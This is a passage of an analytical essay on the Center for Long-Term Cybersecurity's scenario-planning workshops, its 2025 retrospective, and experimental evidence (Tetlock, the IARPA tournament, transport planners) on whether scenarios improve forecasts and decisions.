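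A few lines cannot represent a city, however, let alone a continent. The slides label the Munich column "Munich/EU". The World Economic Forum's *Cybersecurity Futures 2030* (2023), about a later round of CLTC workshops, calls the regional labels "imperfect proxies" because a single workshop in New Delhi cannot represent India, nor one in Kigali Africa. It also warns of recency bias, because people interpret a scenario through whatever is on their minds that month. In 2023, participants brought up artificial intelligence ten times as often as other emerging technologies. The same bias probably affected the Hong Kong answers in 2018, which mentioned Cambridge Analytica, a firm whose misuse of Facebook data had become a scandal that March.

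One remedy would be to hold two workshops in the same city a few months apart. If their results differ as much as those from Munich and Singapore did, the differences between cities may have more to do with who attended, or with that week's news, than with region.

### From reactions to decisions

CLTC used the workshops to develop a tool for people who wanted to know what action to take immediately. In the version on the slides, users place a development on a chart by its probability (high or low) and its effect on American interests (best or worst). The government must prevent likely harms and hedge against less likely ones, and it should aim to maximise likely benefits and "invest smartly" in unlikely ones. Participants commonly feared that manipulated data would become so hard to detect that institutions dependent on trust would collapse, and they rated this a likely harm. They thought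 it less likely that advanced technologies would combine to take decisions away from humans.

The tool is hard to reconcile with Weber's own advice. He tells clients that no future is simply best or worst, and in 2016 CLTC saw little use in debating which scenario was more likely. But the chart ranks single developments, not whole futures, and anyone with a limited budget has to set priorities. It also gives the hospital group a rough probability for its encryption decision, though probably too rough, since the break-even point was 10 percent and many people would call 15 percent "low".

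### The post-pandemic and 2030 sets

In 2020 the pandemic led the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) to write another set of scenarios, for 2025, barely two years after the first. In *Scenarios for the Post-Pandemic Future of Cybersecurity, UC Berkeley CLCT*, Lynch (2020) recommended the set to a mailing list as thought-provoking and not highly technical. CLTC presented the scenarios in its annual letter as its own work and named no individual writers, so the letter does not establish whether Weber wrote any of them. It also refers readers to an interview with Weber and Ann Cleaveland, the center's executive director, about taking the long view.

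It makes sense to replace a set of scenarios when an event undermines an assumption that they all share, and the pandemic was a good reason to reconsider them because it moved so much of life online. But a group that rewrites its scenarios after every major headline is just reacting to the news again.

CLTC developed four scenarios for 2030 between January and April 2023. The World Economic Forum credits Andrew Reddie and Ruby Booth with leading this work and does not list Weber among the contributors. The stated purpose, as with the 2025 scenarios, was to examine trade-offs between goals and values. CLTC and its partners then held workshops on the scenarios in Dubai, Washington, Kigali, New Delhi and Singapore, and online with European participants. Almost no one in the workshops still thought it possible or desirable to stop personal data from circulating altogether. Participants wanted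 a fair return for their data instead. In Rwanda, they worried that companies were developing AI models without African data.

The two rounds of workshops allow a rough comparison over five years. Singapore's participants were still confident in their government in 2023, this time in its ability to manage the country's dependence on foreign technology. In the United States, the first workshop's answer was large firms, while participants in 2023 argued over whether government or business was in charge of trust. But the first American workshop was in Palo Alto, in Silicon Valley, and the second was in Washington, so the change may be due more to the choice of city than to the five years between them.

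## How scenarios fare against events and experiments

In May 2025, Weber and Nick Merrill, who directs Berkeley's Daylight Lab, published a review of the four scenarios that CLTC had written for that year. They listed what the scenarios got right, underestimated and missed, and what nobody could have foreseen. They were hard on themselves in places, but they were judging their own work and gave no criteria from 2018 for what would count as a success.

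### What the scenarios got right

Merrill and Weber write that they "correctly anticipated" that AI and quantum computing would advance in sudden steps rather than smoothly. Their main example is generative AI, which abruptly changed expectations and investment after 2022. They also say they foresaw that governments would treat advanced technologies as national assets. The United States has since subsidised chip factories through its CHIPS Act and restricted exports to China.

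The claim about national assets is stronger than the claim about sudden steps. "Quantum Leap" is about governments trying to keep a technology from spreading, and export controls on chips are an attempt to do that with a different technology. But some technology or other advances abruptly in most decades, and none of the four scenarios, as Merrill and Weber summarise them, is about AI that writes text or makes pictures. Their evidence on quantum computing is that NIST, the US standards agency, brought forward its timetable for replacing vulnerable encryption. NIST might have done so because the machines are improving faster than expected, or because it has become more cautious.

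Merrill and Weber also repeat that scenarios cannot precisely predict the future, which is hard to reconcile with taking credit for correct anticipation. Weber had already taken both positions in a February 2019 press release, where he said that none of the stories would "come true" in a strict sense, but that elements of each were likely to be part of the future. This is a very safe prediction. If a scenario contains 20 independent details, each with a 10 percent chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. Finding a few elements of each scenario in the real 2025 therefore shows little unless someone also counts the elements that never appeared, and the review doesn't include that count.

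It is just as easy to find matches in the events of 2026. In April, the AI company Anthropic limited access to a model with strong hacking ability to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, June 2026). *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) says that the two companies had restricted access to findings about weaknesses in cryptography. An admirer of the scenarios could see "Quantum Leap" in the attempt to contain a code-breaking technology, and "Trust Us" in the use of AI to protect large institutions. But the technology was AI, not a quantum computer, and companies were containing it. *Cybersecurity Futures Workshop* (NSI, 2019) makes "Quantum Leap" credible by suggesting that governments might already be ahead of the private sector, whereas in 2026 the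 companies had to tell the government what they had found. If a government had made the discoveries and kept them from the companies, the admirer could have called that a match too.

### What they underestimated and missed

Merrill and Weber think they underestimated how quickly companies and governments would become intertwined. They cite OpenAI, which in 2025 was a nonprofit with for-profit subsidiaries and worked with defence agencies. They also say the scenarios did not adequately explore open-source AI, whose governance fits neither the state nor the market. They expected conflict over digital identity but did not foresee that fake video would become good enough to cast doubt on real video.

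The scenarios missed the importance of where researchers work. Scientists who moved between DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic took crucial knowledge with them and sped up AI progress generally, so a country's immigration policy became part of its technology policy.

Merrill and Weber also missed the growth of ransomware, which they call "an ironic and unacceptable miss". Ransomware spread mainly because of a new business model, in which developers rent their software to other criminals. They conclude that they had concentrated on technologies and neglected incentives. This is the most useful part of the review because the next group can act on it by asking who could make money from misusing each new technology in a scenario.

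### What nobody could have seen

Merrill and Weber put two developments in this category, the pandemic and attacks through suppliers. Their example of a supplier attack is the SolarWinds hack, which came to light in December 2020. Hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to the company's network software, and thousands of organisations installed it because they trusted the source.

Attackers had already done this in June 2017, when Russian military hackers used updates to a Ukrainian accounting program to spread NotPetya, software that destroyed data. It reached companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk, and the White House later estimated the damage at about $10 billion. According to the 2019 press release, CLTC developed the scenarios in 2017 and took them to workshops in 2018. Even if the team had finished its drafts before June 2017, it had more than a year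 to add an attack of this kind. Nobody could have named SolarWinds in 2018, but anyone writing about cybersecurity could have described an attack through a trusted update, so its absence from the scenarios counts as a miss.

The pandemic was foreseeable too. Axios' *A new science of prediction*, published in October 2020, points to several outbreaks of new diseases in the previous twenty years and countless reports and war games that warned of a pandemic. Nobody could have given the date, but Weber's method has a step for such events, and the team could have listed a pandemic as a wild card. Whether the pandemic counts as foreseeable matters because a group that decides it could not have foreseen an event has no reason to change how it works.

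### Tetlock's experiment on Canada

An experiment can avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides beforehand what to measure. Philip Tetlock, whose team later won the IARPA forecasting tournaments, reported an experiment on scenarios in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He had political experts imagine different futures for the Japanese economy and for Canada, which Quebec's separatists were threatening to break up. Econlib, an economics website, described the results in January 2006. Before the exercise, the probabilities the experts gave the possible outcomes added up to about 100 percent, as they should when exactly one outcome must happen. After the Canadian exercise, they added up to 158 percent on average. The experts had also raised the probabilities of events that did not happen, so the exercise made them less accurate.

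For example, an expert might give four possible outcomes a 25 percent chance each, then spend an hour on each one, working out how it could come about, until each seems more like 40 percent. The total is now 160 percent, although the expert has learned nothing about Canada that would justify the increases.

The stories themselves encourage the mistake. Suppose that Quebec holds a referendum, the separatists win, Quebec leaves, the remaining provinces quarrel, and Alberta applies to join the United States. If each step is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance of all five happening is about 33 percent. As with the ransom story, the added detail makes the whole more convincing but less likely. Someone who finds each step plausible may conclude that the whole story is about 80 percent likely.

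Tetlock calls experts who draw on many ideas "foxes" and those who rely on one big theory "hedgehogs". Foxes are usually better forecasters, but in this experiment foxes who specialised in the subject inflated their probabilities most. They probably knew enough to fill each story with convincing detail and were open-minded enough to take every story seriously, while hedgehogs dismissed stories that did not fit their theory. This is awkward for scenario planners, who would want open-minded specialists to take part.

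Participants can leave an exercise with an exaggerated sense of how likely a story is even if, as Weber could point out, he never asks them for the odds of whole scenarios. The hospital group, for example, should encrypt its old records only if the chance that gangs will sell them is above 10 percent. If the true chance is 7 percent and an exercise inflates it in the same proportion as the Canadian total, the group will put it at 11 percent and waste money on encryption. It would be safer to have people estimate the probabilities before they hear the stories, and to check afterwards that they still add up to 100 percent.

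### The forecasting tournament

Thinking about scenarios does not always make forecasts worse. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment from the first year of the IARPA competition, 2011–12. The researchers randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to receive scenario training, probability training or no training, and to work alone, alone but able to see other people's forecasts, or in a team. The volunteers answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012.

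The scenario training taught people to imagine more futures and to use decision trees, which lay out what could follow from each event. The probability training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence. Each training took about 45 minutes.

The researchers used the original version of the Brier score, which also counts the squared error for the event's not happening. For yes-or-no questions this doubles the score, so a 70 percent forecast of an event that happens scores 0.18 instead of 0.09, and the worst possible score is 2. Somebody who always answers "50 percent" scores 0.5. These are the average scores for questions that were open for at least a month:

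| Training | Alone, first week | Alone, last week | Team, first week | Team, last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Over the whole year, people with scenario training did modestly better than people with no training, and people with probability training did modestly better than both. In the first week of a question, scenario training improved the average score of people working alone by 0.03. By the last week, when they knew more, untrained people working alone had improved by 0.13. Teams with scenario training did slightly worse that week than untrained teams. It is less certain that probability training is better than scenario training than that either is better than none. Among people who worked alone and attempted more than 30 questions, the two courses did about equally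 well.

Thinking about scenarios helped here, though it had hurt Tetlock's experts, perhaps because people had been trained to avoid the mistake those experts made over Canada. They were taught not to overpredict change and not to give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent.

However, the tournament provides little evidence about full scenario exercises. Its questions stayed open for 102 days on average, while CLTC's scenarios were set several years ahead. A 45-minute online course is also very different from the interviews and group work of a GBN exercise.

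### Do scenarios improve decisions?

Scenario planners' more basic reply is that accuracy is the wrong test. Chermack and colleagues, who introduced a 2026 journal issue on the method, describe its purpose as better strategy and learning "without trying to predict the future". That is reasonable, since a plan can be good even if none of the scenarios behind it comes true. But then someone has to show that scenarios improve decisions, and Chermack and colleagues concede that there are no standard objective criteria even for the quality of a scenario. One article in the issue examined how 24 large Australian companies reported on the climate scenarios they must now produce. Many treated the work as a compliance exercise, and only some could point to a change in what they did.

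The most realistic experiments come from American transport planning. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) worked with executives and officials who were advising public agencies on thirty-year plans for roads, railways and ports. Each expert spent the morning of a workshop on one scenario and heard about the others after lunch. At a federal agency, 27 experts also chose between less and more flexible ways to invest, such as building specific projects or setting aside money for a type of infrastructure. The share of their recommendations that favored the least flexible option fell from 65 percent before the workshop to 50 percent afterwards.

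Flexibility is useful when nobody knows what the next thirty years will bring, so this counts in the method's favour. But the evidence is weak, because there was no control group and the questionnaire told the experts which options were more flexible, so some may have guessed what the organisers hoped to see. The workshops also did not correct overconfidence. At an ocean port, the experts' average confidence in their recommendations was 81 percent both before and after the workshop.

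More worryingly, experts at the port workshop often changed their minds about an investment after working on one scenario, and they tended to change them to suit that scenario. When the scenario's group had found an investment useful, 63 percent of the changes were in its favour, and when the group had found it wasteful, 69 percent were against it. Yet the researchers had assigned the scenarios at random, so being given one was no evidence that it was more likely to happen. Some experts may have discovered real advantages that they had overlooked, but the pattern would also appear if a vivid story had made its future seem more likely, as in Tetlock's experiment. If an organisation let each department study only one scenario, the departments would probably argue for different investments.

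The best recent evidence on decisions comes from a laboratory experiment in Healey and Hodgkinson's *Overcoming strategic persistence* (2024). People played a business game of several rounds in which a strategy that had worked stopped working. Players who had imagined different futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore more likely to switch to the one that won. This is better evidence than a questionnaire because it concerns what people did. But players could succeed only by changing strategy, and the same willingness to switch might have hurt them in a game where the old strategy remained the best one. A fair test would include both kinds of game and see whether scenarios help people tell them apart.

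The exercise also helped less when players had been very successful with the old strategy. One case from Chermack and colleagues suggests that this happens outside the laboratory too. In 2006, leaders at NASA's Johnson Space Center rejected scenarios that gave private companies a larger role in human spaceflight, because many of them thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. The center later formed partnerships with industry and adopted some of the scenarios' language. The study's lead researcher, who had worked at NASA for more than thirty years, credits the scenarios with starting the change. They may have, but the growth of companies such as SpaceX would have pushed the center in the same direction anyway.

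### Attaching forecasts to a scenario

In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), Scoblic and Tetlock recommend combining scenarios with forecasts, arguing that scenarios give too broad a view of the future and forecasts give too narrow a view. A government cannot decide what to do from scenarios for China that range from triumph to collapse, or from the chance of a naval skirmish by December. Scoblic and Tetlock propose writing the scenarios first, then giving each one a set of short-term questions that forecasters can answer with probabilities.

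Scoblic and Tetlock say each question has to pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future would be able to answer it without asking what it meant. "Will I fall in love?" fails, while "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes. The questions should also be varied, so that no single event determines the result. They should be short-term, because Scoblic and Tetlock accept that even the best forecasters do little better than guessing when they look three to five years ahead.

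Suppose the hospital group had tried this with "Trust Us" in early 2019. The question "Will hospitals trust AI with their security?" fails the test because it doesn't define trust. So the group first picks the part of the story that would affect its plans, which is that by the end of 2025 most large American hospital groups let an AI system repair their networks without a person's approval. It gives this a 10 percent chance, then writes two questions that forecasters can answer sooner.

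- By the end of 2020, will at least two of the five largest American cyber insurers publicly offer lower premiums to customers who let software make such repairs?
- By the end of 2020, will the federal regulator of medical devices publish rules that let an AI system change a device's software without approval for each change?

The group thinks the insurers' discount has a 60 percent chance if hospitals are on the way to "Trust Us" and a 10 percent chance if they are not. If the chance of "Trust Us" is 10 percent, the overall chance of the discount should be 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 10, or 15 percent. Six months later, forecasters put the chance of the discount at 30 percent. If the group's 60 and 10 percent estimates are right, that forecast implies a 40 percent chance of "Trust Us", because 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 10 = 30.

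The forecast might have risen for some other reason, such as a price war between insurers, so the group also needs the question about the regulator. Suppose it gave the new rules a 50 percent chance if the world was heading toward "Trust Us" and 5 percent otherwise. The overall chance of the rules would have been 9.5 percent at the start and should now be 23 percent. If forecasters still say about 10 percent, the group should suspect a price war and hold off changing its plans. If they say 23 percent, it has good reason to start preparing, even though neither event has happened yet and an ordinary early indicator would still show nothing.

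Such questions would also have made the 2025 review much easier to trust. If CLTC had published twenty of them in 2018 with its own probabilities, anyone could have calculated CLTC's Brier score. Merrill and Weber end their review with three tensions to watch before 2030, including whether people or machines will make important decisions and whether AI systems will give up transparency for performance. They give no dates or measures for any of them, so a review in 2030 would be hard to trust for the same reason.

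Forecasters objected to the proposal. According to Tetlock and Scoblic (2021), in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, several of the six commentaries on it expressed doubt that the two methods could be combined under deep uncertainty, when the chances may be impossible to quantify. The hospital example shows why this matters, because the 30 percent comes from forecasters whose record can be checked, but the 60 and 10 percent are the group's own guesses about how the world works. If the chance of the discount outside "Trust Us" were 25 percent rather than 10, a forecast of 30 percent would imply only a 14 percent chance of the scenario.

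It is also hard to know which events are worth asking about. Axios gives the example of the gene-editing technique CRISPR. No journalist wrote about the original paper when it appeared in 2012, but the technique won its discoverers a Nobel Prize in 2020. The questions also come from the scenarios, so they leave out whatever the scenarios leave out. Questions about the four futures for 2025 would have shown whether quantum computing was spreading, but a team that had not thought of ransomware would not have asked about it.
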